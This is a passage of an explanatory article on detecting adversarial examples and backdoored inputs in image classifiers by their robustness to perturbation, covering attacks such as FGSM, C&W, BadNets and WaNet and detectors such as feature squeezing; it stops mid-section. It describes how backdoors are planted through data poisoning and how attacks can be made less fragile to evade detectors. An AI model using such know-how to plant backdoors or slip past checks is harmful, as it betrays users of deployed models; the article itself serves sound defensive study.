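# Detecting Backdoored Inputs and Adversarial Examples by Their Robustness to Perturbation

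## What are adversarial examples, backdoors and robustness scores?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, in a way tailored to that input, so that an unmodified neural network misclassifies it. A backdoored input contains a trigger, such as a sticker or a faint pattern, and someone has already tampered with the network's training data or weights so that the trigger produces a chosen answer. A clean input has neither an adversarial change nor a trigger. All three can look alike to a person. One family of detectors tries to tell them apart by perturbing each input slightly and measuring how easily the network's prediction changes. Adversarial examples are expected to be unusually fragile and backdoored inputs unusually stable. Most of this research uses images.

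### Classifiers and distances

A classifier is a function from inputs to class probabilities. The input is an image written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. A 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digit from MNIST, a widely used practice dataset, becomes a list of 784 numbers. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, becomes a list of 3,072. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) write the network as a function $F$ with outputs $F(x)_i$ between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, $C(x)=\arg\max_i F(x)_i$, and that probability is the network's confidence. The decision boundary is the set of points in input space where $C(x)$ changes from one class to another.

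Attackers and defenders both need a measure of how large a change to an image is. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the pixels, three measures are common:

- $L_0$, the number of pixels that change
- $L_2$, the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$
- $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i|$

Turning one black pixel of an MNIST digit fully white is a change of size 1 under the $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 instead gives an $L_0$ distance of 784, an $L_2$ distance of $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$ and an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1. The second change is ten times smaller than the first under $L_\infty$ but nearly three times larger under $L_2$, so a distance means little without its norm. The pixel scale matters too. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses pixel values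 from 0 to 255, so its perturbation limit of 16 is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly.

### Adversarial examples

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who posed the attack as a search for the nearest image with a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta)=t,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

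The last condition keeps the result a valid image. This is a targeted attack. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so the first condition becomes $C(x+\delta)\neq C(x)$. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, call the size of the smallest label-changing $\delta$ the robustness of the classifier at $x$. It is the distance from $x$ to the nearest decision boundary, known as the margin. An attacker looking for the smallest change and a defender measuring the margin are therefore solving the same problem, which is why many of the detectors use methods from attacks.

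On simple MNIST networks, Szegedy and colleagues brought accuracy down to zero with adversarial distortions of only about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise roughly sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the networks still labeled about half of them correctly. The direction of a change matters far more than its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation. Suppose a unit adds up $n$ pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of average magnitude $m$. Moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$, while the $L_\infty$ size of the change stays at $\epsilon$. Random noise isn't aligned with the weights, so most of its effect cancels out.

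Four attack methods recur throughout the literature on detection. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, applies this argument in a single step:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. With $\epsilon=0.25$, FGSM made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, so rejecting low-confidence predictions would have caught few of these errors.

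BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result after each one so that no pixel ends up more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to put the image just across the boundary. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimises $\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot g(x+\delta)$, where $g$ is at most zero exactly when the network gives the target label, and $c$ balances the two terms.

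DeepFool and the basic form of C&W search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. FGSM always makes a change of the full size $\epsilon$, even when a smaller one would work. C&W also has a parameter, $\kappa$, that controls how far the target class's score must exceed the others. Carlini and Wagner set it to zero for their main attacks, but an attacker who raises it gets an adversarial example that is farther past the decision boundary and so less fragile.

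### Backdoors

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a large network, or downloads a trained one, because training is expensive. The user accepts the model if it is accurate enough on a private set of test images. A dishonest trainer can pass this check and still plant behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, because the user's test images do not contain the trigger.

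BadNets, the attack in that paper, poisons the training data. The attacker stamps a small fixed pattern, called the trigger, on some of the training images, labels those images as the class they want, and trains as usual. For MNIST, the trigger was as little as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the images with it. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. Their backdoored sign detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

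Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, write the backdoor attack as an optimisation problem to set beside the adversarial one. Let $\theta$ be the weights of an honest model $f_\theta$ and $\theta^*$ the weights the attacker delivers:

$$\min_{\theta^*,\,\delta}\ \|\theta^*-\theta\|+\lambda\|\delta\|$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad f_{\theta^*}(x)=f_\theta(x)\ \text{ and }\ f_{\theta^*}(x+\delta)\neq f_\theta(x)\quad\text{for all } x$$

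The attacker now chooses the weights as well as the perturbation, and $\lambda$ sets how much keeping the trigger small matters relative to keeping the change in the weights small. The two conditions must hold for every input at once. Solving this problem directly is hard, so attackers usually poison the training data instead.

The expression $x+\delta$ does not cover all later attacks, because a trigger need not be a fixed pattern added to the pixels. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a more general form, in which $f(x)=y$ for a clean image and $f(B(x))=c(y)$ for a backdoored one, where the function $B$ inserts the trigger. In an all-to-one attack, $c(y)$ is the same target label for every image, while in an all-to-all attack it depends on the true label. For example, an all-to-all attack might make the model classify each digit as the next one up.

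Three other backdoors appear alongside BadNets in most experiments. One of them, Blended, comes from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017). It mixes a pattern into the picture instead of pasting a patch over part of it. The attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. Adding about 50 poisoned images to some 600,000 clean ones was enough for an attack success rate above 90% on face recognition.

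WaNet bends each image slightly, using the same distortion field every time. Nguyen and Tran also trained the network on correctly labeled images with noisy versions of that distortion, so that only the exact warp would set off the backdoor. Human inspectors misjudged 28% of the images in the WaNet test, against under 8% for each of the older triggers. ISSBA, the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), hides the same attacker-chosen string in every image as invisible noise, but the noise that encodes it differs from image to image.

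*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that, besides poisoning data, attackers can also plant a backdoor by editing the weights of a released model or by flipping single bits in the memory of the machine that runs it. Two numbers describe a backdoor, however it was planted: the backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs, and the attack success rate, which here means the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model gives the attacker's label.

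| | Adversarial example | Backdoored input |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The input | The training data or weights, and later the input |
| When the tampering happens | After training, while the network is in use | Before deployment; the trigger comes later |
| Reach of the perturbation | Made for one input | One trigger, or one rule for making triggers, works on nearly all inputs |
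| Result on an honestly trained network | Wrong label | Usually the correct label |

The distinction in the third row has exceptions. Gu and colleagues mention universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that make clean networks misclassify many different images, and ISSBA computes its noise separately for each image. The fourth row is the better test. *Attack as Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) even claims that backdoored and normal inputs do not differ at all under a clean model. *BadNets* did find some difference. A yellow square on traffic signs cut a clean detector's average accuracy from 90% to 82%, and a backdoored detector's from 86.4% to 1.3%.

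### What a detector computes

A detector takes an input and a model, computes a number, and flags the input if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The defender can set this threshold using only clean inputs, which is useful because they rarely have a sample of the attack. For example, they can score 10,000 clean inputs and choose the value that only 100 exceed.

A robustness score is a number of this kind that says how firmly a prediction holds. One version reports how much perturbation the prediction withstands, and the ideal is the margin itself:

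$$\rho_p(x)=\min\{\|\delta\|_p : C(x+\delta)\neq C(x)\}$$

Another score fixes the perturbation and measures how much the prediction changes, for instance as the share of random noise patterns $\eta$ that change the label, $\Pr_\eta[C(x+\eta)\neq C(x)]$. If 7 of 100 noisy copies of an image get a new label, the score is 0.07. The margin is more principled, but computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks. Zhao and colleagues report that a leading verification tool needed more than 100 seconds on average to check a single robustness property of a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 images. Practical detectors therefore use proxies such as the attack cost, which is the number of steps an adversarial attack needs to change the label. Very low and very high robustness can both be suspicious, so a defender concerned about both adversarial examples and backdoors needs a lower and an upper threshold.

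All of this concerns a single input. Judging a whole model is a separate task, which a defender performs once, before deployment, often without any malicious inputs to examine. If the test finds a backdoor, the defender rejects the model. An input detector instead leaves a possibly backdoored model running and tries to stop the queries that would exploit it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, assume that the model contains a backdoor and look only for the images that carry the trigger.

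The scores a defender can compute depend on their access to the model. A defender who sees only labels can count how often they change under noise. With probabilities, the defender can also measure drops in confidence that don't change the label. Gradients allow the defender to run FGSM or BIM against the input. With the weights, the defender can read the activity of internal neurons, or alter the model and check which predictions stay the same. Most methods also need clean inputs.

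Attackers also differ in what they know. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) separates knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the detector. An attacker may know nothing about the detector, only its general technique, or every detail. An attack designed around a known detector is called an adaptive attack. Results against attackers who know nothing about a detector are weak evidence of how it would perform against an adaptive attack.

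### Measuring a detector

The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags. A stricter threshold flags fewer inputs, which lowers both rates. Jin and colleagues follow common practice and plot the two rates against each other as the threshold varies, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

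The area under that curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three malicious inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The malicious input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, clean inputs tend to score as more suspicious than malicious ones. This happens when a detector flags unusually stable inputs but the malicious ones are less stable than the clean ones.

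A detector with a high AUROC can still be nearly useless in practice, because malicious inputs are usually rare. For example, a detector with a 99% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate has an AUROC of at least 0.98. In a test with equal numbers of clean and malicious inputs, 99% of its alarms would be correct. But if only 100 of a million inputs are malicious, it raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

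## Where do malicious inputs lie relative to the decision boundary?

When an attacker alters an image, part of the change carries it to the decision boundary, and whatever is left over carries it past. The left-over part limits the margin of the malicious input. Take an image $x$ that the network labels correctly and an altered copy $x'$ that gets the attacker's label. All points within the margin $\rho(x)$ of $x$ share the label of $x$, and all points within $\rho(x')$ of $x'$ share the label of $x'$. The two labels differ, so the two neighbourhoods cannot overlap:

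$$\rho(x)+\rho(x')\le\|x'-x\|$$

A malicious input's distance from the decision boundary is at most the length of the perturbation minus the clean image's margin, which is the clean image's own distance from the boundary. This holds in any norm and for a boundary of any shape. An adversarial perturbation is usually only slightly longer than the margin, because the attacker tries to keep the change small, so the adversarial example lies close to the boundary. A trigger can be much longer than the margin, so a backdoored input can lie deep inside the target class.

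### How far each attack moves an input

Attacks that minimise the change to an image, such as DeepFool and the basic form of C&W, stop just past the boundary. With DeepFool's 2% overshoot, an image that started 1 unit from the boundary ends up about 0.02 units beyond it. FGSM takes a step of fixed size, which can move an image farther past the boundary. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) reports a root-mean-square change of 0.219 per pixel for successful FGSM attacks on an MNIST network, compared with 0.073 for C&W.

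Clean images tend to be farther from the decision boundary than adversarial examples because of training. Zhao and colleagues argue that a network learns the features that many images of a class share, and that this moves those images, and new ones like them, away from the boundary. An adversarial example gets its new label through a search for a perturbation that changes the network's prediction, and training has not moved it farther into that class.

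*Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* describes a trigger as shifting every image in the same direction and by the same distance, so that distance must be large enough for even the image that has to move farthest to cross the decision boundary.

That 2020 paper illustrates the case of two classes. As a numerical example, suppose three clean images lie 0.5, 1 and 3 units from the boundary of the target class, and the trigger moves each of them the same distance straight towards it. To convert all three, the trigger must move them more than 3 units. If it moves them 3.2 units, they end up 2.7, 2.2 and 0.2 units past the boundary. An adversarial attack would move them just over 0.5, 1 and 3 units, so each would end up just past the boundary.

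Training adds to the effect because giving the target label more probability keeps lowering the loss, so the response to the trigger continues to strengthen after the network already predicts that label. *How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset* (2024) concludes from theory and experiments that poisoned images withstand perturbation better than clean ones. *NCCR* (2025) reports the same for BadNets but not for faint Blended triggers, which a small perturbation can destroy.

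By this inequality, a backdoored input can have a larger margin than its own clean version only if the clean version's margin is less than half the length of the trigger. The one-pixel MNIST trigger of *BadNets* changes an image by at most 1 in $L_2$, so the two margins add up to at most 1. In He and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, C&W needed an average $L_2$ change of about 2 to alter a digit's label. The backdoor therefore seems to bring the target class unusually close to every clean digit. Consistent with this, *Odyssey* (2020) estimated margins with DeepFool and found that they were smaller on average in models whose backdoor sends many classes to one target than in clean models. Some of the contrast between backdoored and clean inputs may arise because the backdoor makes clean inputs less stable.

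### The hyperplane hypothesis

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, propose a specific shape for the backdoor's part of input space. Their attacker overwrites some pixels and leaves the others alone:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot t$$

The mask $m$ is 1 at the pixels the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, $t$ holds the trigger's pixel values, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For example, if images have three pixels $(a,b,c)$ and the trigger sets the third to 0.9, every stamped image has the form $(a,b,0.9)$, so all stamped images lie on one plane.

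The paper's theorem concerns a backdoor that is complete (it works on every stamped image) and precise (no other pattern sets it off). The inputs that activate such a backdoor form exactly the flat set $\{x: Ax=b\}$, where $A$ is a diagonal matrix with the mask on its diagonal and $b=At$. Wang and colleagues call this set a hyperplane. Strictly, a hyperplane has one dimension fewer than the space around it, while a trigger that fixes nine pixel values produces a set with nine fewer dimensions.

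No accurate network can fully meet both conditions, because a mask that covers the whole picture could replace it with a genuine image of the target class, which the network should give the target label. A perfectly precise backdoor would also have zero margin, since the slightest change to a trigger pixel would move the image off the plane and switch the backdoor off. Backdoored inputs can be stable only because real networks also respond to patterns close to the trigger, which gives the plane some thickness.

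Wang and colleagues trained a small network on two-dimensional points, using a trigger that set the second coordinate to 0.6. The network gave the target label to a region around the line where that coordinate equals 0.6. As the share of poisoned training points rose from 7.5% to 15%, the region came closer to the ideal.

If the hypothesis is right, the stability of a backdoored input depends on which pixels change. Changes outside the trigger move the image along the plane and leave the prediction the same, while changes to the trigger can quickly deactivate the backdoor. A 3-by-3 patch covers only nine of the 1,024 pixel positions in a CIFAR-10 image, so most of the noise spread over the whole image misses it. This argument fits triggers that overwrite pixels, but it does not carry over directly to Blended, which mixes its pattern with the image, or to WaNet, which warps the image.

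### Noise near a flat boundary

A simple model shows how the margin affects a noise test. Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes, and an input lies at $L_2$ distance $d$ from it. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part is also Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, however many pixels the image has. The label therefore changes with probability

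$$\Pr[\text{label changes}]=\Phi(-d/s)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The margins in this table are illustrative.

| Noise size $s$ | Adversarial example, $d=0.1$ | Clean input, $d=1$ | Backdoored input, $d=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 46% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 49% | 37% | 16% |

Small noise separates adversarial examples from clean inputs. At $s=0.5$ their flip rates differ by 40 percentage points, while clean and backdoored inputs differ by only 2. Large noise does better at separating clean from backdoored inputs: at $s=3$ the difference is 21 points. For two margins $d_1<d_2$, calculus gives the noise size that makes the difference largest:

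$$s^2=\frac{d_2^2-d_1^2}{2\ln(d_2/d_1)}$$

That comes to 0.46 for the adversarial and clean margins and 1.9 for the clean and backdoored margins, so no single noise level is best for detecting both adversarial examples and backdoored inputs.

The model leaves out several complications. Clean images have different margins, and one near the boundary looks just like an adversarial example. Real networks have more than two classes, and noise can damage a trigger in ways that a single flat boundary does not capture. The most important omission is curvature. With a flat boundary, the flip rate never exceeds 50%, because at least half of all directions lead away from it. Around real adversarial examples, nearly every direction can lead back across the boundary.

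### Random directions, worst-case directions and curvature

The margin is the shortest distance from an image to the decision boundary, and a random direction is almost never the shortest route. In $n$ dimensions, a random step of length 1 moves an image only about $1/\sqrt n$ towards a given flat boundary, so the step has to be roughly $\sqrt n$ times as long as the margin to cross it. This factor is 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10.

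Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relation for linear classifiers, up to constants and with high probability. They also showed that the factor falls to about $\sqrt{n/m}$ if an attacker can search for the best direction within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, so searching 1% of the dimensions reduces it to 10. In an earlier linear example with 2,500 dimensions, from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as an adversarial change to alter the label 1% of the time. The ratio is below $\sqrt{2500}=50$ partly because that 1% threshold is so low.

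Fawzi and colleagues' estimates for curved boundaries assume that the curvature is very small. For one random direction and a CIFAR-10 image, their condition requires a radius of curvature at least 15,000 times the margin. They report that the estimates nevertheless fit state-of-the-art networks accurately.

Adversarial examples may lie in much more tightly curved regions, where the margin alone poorly predicts the effect of noise. One could lie, for instance, 0.1 units inside a ball of radius 10, in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Noise with $s=0.05$ has a length of about 2.8, nearly all of it parallel to the nearest part of the boundary. The noisy image ends up about $\sqrt{9.9^2+2.8^2}=10.3$ units from the centre, so it leaves the ball almost every time. With a flat boundary, the same margin and noise give a flip rate of 2%.

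The experiments of He and colleagues suggest that C&W examples lie close to the decision boundary in most directions. Starting from each image, they moved outwards in 1,000 random directions for CIFAR-10 and 1,568 for MNIST, and recorded the distance at which the label first changed and the new label. In the typical cases they plot, a short step in nearly every direction returned a low-confidence C&W example to its original class. Clean images had to move much farther before their label changed, and they reached a wider mix of classes, although this difference in mix was smaller on CIFAR-10. FGSM examples were more robust to random noise than C&W examples but less robust than clean images.

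He et al. also summarised each image by its minimum and median distance to the boundary over all directions. On MNIST, no threshold on either number cleanly separated clean images from adversarial examples that the attacker had deliberately placed farther past the boundary. Training a network on adversarial examples brought the boundary closer to clean images on MNIST but moved it farther away on CIFAR-10.

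*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) turns the noise test into a measure of distance. The $\gamma$-persistence of an input is the largest noise size up to which at least a fraction $\gamma$ of noisy copies keep their label. The paper mostly uses $\gamma=0.7$ and finds the persistence by bisection, adjusting the noise size until about 70% of labels are unchanged. Near a flat boundary, 0.7-persistence would be 1.9 times the margin. Unlike the margin, persistence is barely affected by a nearby region with a different label if random noise almost never reaches it.

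| Network | Images | Persistence, clean | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer, strongest regularisation | MNIST | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | MNIST | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | MNIST | 0.793 | 0.093 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

In the larger networks, adversarial examples are less stable than clean inputs, as expected. The difference is a factor of 13 for VGG16, though the ImageNet figures come from photographs of a single class, goldfinches. In the simplest networks the order reverses. Those networks were hard to fool, and the attack had to alter the digits so much that they often ended up more stable than clean ones. The average change per pixel was 0.278 in the single-layer network, compared with 0.10 in the convolutional one. Adversarial examples have small margins because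 the attacker changes the input as little as possible, so the margins are no longer small when the attack needs a large change.

Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along the straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial copy that VGG16 labelled as an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped suddenly at the boundary. Near a flat boundary, points at equal distances on either side would have equal persistence, so the drop suggests that the boundary curves around the adversarial example.

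### Measured margins

CLEVER, short for Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for Network Robustness, estimates the margin without running an attack. Let $g_j(x)$ be the amount by which the score of the predicted class exceeds the score of class $j$. If $g_j$ cannot change by more than $L_j$ per unit of distance anywhere near $x$, then the network cannot switch to class $j$ within a distance of $g_j(x)/L_j$. For example, if $g_j(x) = 4$ and $L_j = 8$, that distance is 0.5. Because $L_j$, the local Lipschitz constant, is hard to find, CLEVER measures the steepness of $g_j$ at many random points around $x$ and estimates the maximum using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The untargeted score is the smallest estimated distance across all other classes. It does not guarantee that the network's prediction stays the same within that distance, because the sample can miss a steeper point.

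Zhao and colleagues computed CLEVER scores for the first 100 MNIST test images that their networks classified correctly, and for malicious versions of those images. They used one clean network and one with a BadNets backdoor, both about 99% accurate. The table gives the untargeted score and the estimated distances to the second-ranked and least likely classes. The JSMA attack alters one pixel at a time.

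| Network and input | Any other class | Second-ranked class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network: clean | 0.0069 | 0.0113 | 0.0206 |
| Clean network: FGSM | 0.0031 | 0.0040 | 0.0110 |
| Clean network: BIM | 0.0022 | 0.0024 | 0.0130 |
| Clean network: JSMA | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0113 |
| Clean network: C&W | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0115 |
| BadNets network: clean | 0.0098 | 0.0173 | 0.0187 |
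| BadNets network: backdoored | 0.0200 | 0.0432 | 0.0489 |

As expected from the geometry, C&W, which minimises its change to the input, produces examples with about one seventieth of the clean score, while FGSM examples keep nearly half. Adversarial examples are close to one particular boundary, usually the one they have just crossed, but their distance to the least likely class is still more than half the clean value. Backdoored inputs score higher than clean inputs in every column, by a factor of 2 to 2.6.

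These results come from one dataset, two small networks and one type of trigger. The differences between the averages are highly significant, with a p-value of about $10^{-41}$ for the untargeted backdoor comparison, but this does not show how many individual images a threshold would misjudge. The clean scores also differ between the two networks, so a threshold set on one would not suit the other. CLEVER is also too slow for routine use. One untargeted score took nearly 450 seconds for an MNIST image and 1,150 for a CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics card. Zhao and colleagues turned to attack cost for this reason.

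*MDTD* (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023) tested the claim about backdoored inputs more widely, with six triggers on each of five image datasets. It estimated the margin, which it calls the certified radius, by adding Gaussian noise to 200 clean and 200 backdoored images in each case. This is a heuristic and does not certify anything, because random noise may miss the direction in which the boundary is closest. The table shows three of the six triggers. The invisible one comes from an attack that keeps the $L_2$ size of its pattern small.

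| Dataset | Clean | BadNets | Blended | Invisible $L_2$ trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.657 | 0.103 | 0.596 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.875 | 0.308 | 0.648 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.308 | 0.663 | 0.749 | 0.239 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.255 | 0.727 | 0.651 | 0.893 |
| Flower102 | 0.038 | 0.189 | 0.634 | 0.269 |

Backdoored images had the larger average radius in 29 of the 30 combinations, all except the invisible trigger on traffic signs. This is much broader support than 100 digits can give, but some of the differences are due in large part to how fragile the clean images were. The clean networks reached only 56% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 51% on Flower102, which may well have left many clean images close to the boundary. On GTSRB and SVHN, where accuracy was near 90%, clean radii were far larger and the ratios much smaller. Rajabi and colleagues used a different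 architecture for those two datasets, so accuracy may not fully explain this. Radii for clean traffic signs also varied widely, with a mean of 0.308 and a standard deviation of 0.326, so many of them must overlap with those of backdoored signs.

### Evidence from vision transformers

More recent work studies larger networks. *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang et al., 2025) found that in convolutional networks, PGD, an iterative attack much like BIM, needs substantially more steps to change the label of a backdoored image than of a clean one. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček et al., 2026) looked for the reason in ViT-B/16, a transformer that splits an image into patches and processes them through 12 blocks.

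Averaging the difference in a network's internal activity between paired images with and without the trigger gives a single "backdoor direction" for each layer. Across 33 backdoored models, adding that direction to the activity for clean images sent 94% of those images to the target class. Removing the direction from the weights cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. So the trigger's effect behaves much like one fixed shift in the network's internal activity, rather than in the pixels.

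Karayalçin and colleagues ran PGD for a fixed 15 steps on backdoored images and 5 on clean ones. On backdoored images, PGD pushed the later layers strongly against the backdoor direction, even when the image ended up in a new wrong class. Between 20% and 50% of the images returned to their original class. They conclude that the extra steps undo the trigger's internal effect. Because the step counts were fixed in advance, the experiment supports an explanation for why backdoored images are harder to attack but does not measure their distance from the decision boundary.

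PGD attacks that started from clean images sometimes found the backdoor. On CIFAR-100 models with 10% poisoned training data, 1,327 of 3,200 attacks ended in the target class when the trigger was BPP, a subtle reduction in the number of colour levels. For Blended, only 7 did. PGD could change each pixel by at most 8/255, which is too little to produce a visible pattern but apparently enough to imitate a subtle one. Such a small trigger also limits how stable the backdoored image can be. If the trigger changes no pixel value by more than 8/255, the $L_\infty$ margins of the clean image and its backdoored copy add up to at most 8/255, so the copy can be the more stable of the two only if the clean image is within 4/255 of the boundary.

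## Can random noise or simple transformations expose adversarial examples?

An adversarial example usually lies close to the decision boundary, so a change that barely affects a clean image may be enough to undo the attack. Several detectors from 2017 to 2019 test this by smoothing the image, rounding its colours or adding random noise, and then running the network again. They differ mainly in whether they compare labels, confidence or the raw scores behind them. Because they all look for outputs that shift easily, they are poorly suited to backdoored inputs, whose triggers often survive such changes to the image.

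### Comparing an image with a simplified copy

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed running the network on both the image $x$ and a simplified copy $x_{\text{sq}}$. If $g(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, the score adds up the differences between the two lists:

$$s(x)=\sum_i |g(x)_i-g(x_{\text{sq}})_i|$$

The score runs from 0, when the probabilities stay the same, to 2, when all the probability moves to other classes. Half the score is the share of probability that moved.

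Xu and colleagues used three kinds of simplification, which they call squeezers. The first reduces the number of colour bits to $i$ by multiplying each pixel value by $2^i-1$, rounding to a whole number and dividing by $2^i-1$. The second, a median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. The third, non-local means, finds similar patches elsewhere in the image and averages them. Because the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, the full detector applies several squeezers and keeps the highest score. Its threshold is set so that at most 5% of a set of clean images score above it.

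For CIFAR-10, the best combination was 5-bit colour, a 2-by-2 median filter and non-local means, with a threshold of 1.1402. The detector therefore flags an image only if more than 57% of the probability moves between classes. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that the network labels it a dog. The probabilities below are invented, but the threshold is real.

| Version of the attacked image | Dog | Cat | Other | Score |
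|---|---|---|---|---|
| As received | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | |
| 5-bit colour | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Non-local means | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| Median filter | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.64 |

The highest score is 1.64, so the detector flags the image. Non-local means alone would not have flagged it at this threshold. If the median filter changes the probabilities for the original photograph from 0.95 cat, 0.03 dog and 0.02 other to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, its median-filter score is 0.30 and the photograph passes.

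Rounding the colours does little here because the rounding steps are small. With 5 bits, neighbouring values are $1/31=0.032$ apart. If pixel values are evenly spread, an attack that shifts a pixel by 0.012 pushes it across a rounding boundary about 37% of the time. The change grows to 0.032 in those pixels and disappears in the rest, which breaks up the attacker's pattern without erasing it. Rounding to a single bit works much better on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, because a change of 0.3 has no effect on any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8.

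Xu and colleagues attacked 100 images from each dataset with up to eleven attacks. They ran each C&W attack twice, once towards the next class in the list and once towards the least likely class. The table shows how many successful adversarial examples the combined detector caught. The figures for all attacks also include attacks that change only a few pixels.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
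|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | Not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| C&W, $L_2$ | 100% | 100% | 91.5–100% |
| C&W, $L_\infty$ | 100% | 98.1–100% | 97.9–100% |
| All attacks | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| False positive rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

The oldest and simplest attacks, FGSM and BIM, were the hardest to detect on colour images. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger changes than their squeezers can undo. That may explain FGSM, but it doesn't fit their measurements for BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM changed images less on average than the $L_\infty$ version of C&W did, in both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, yet the detector caught barely half of the BIM examples and nearly all of the C&W ones. The size of a change therefore doesn't reliably predict how easily a filter will undo it. Each figure for a single attack is based on only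 about 50 images.

The false positive rates are high for a system that mostly receives clean images. When Xu and colleagues tightened the CIFAR-10 threshold to lower the rate to 1.28%, the detector caught only 61.9% of successful attacks.

### Measuring the drop in confidence

Random noise can replace the filters. Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, add Gaussian noise $\eta$ to the image and record the relative drop in confidence in the original label $c$:

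$$r=\frac{F(x)_c-F(x+\eta)_c}{F(x)_c}$$

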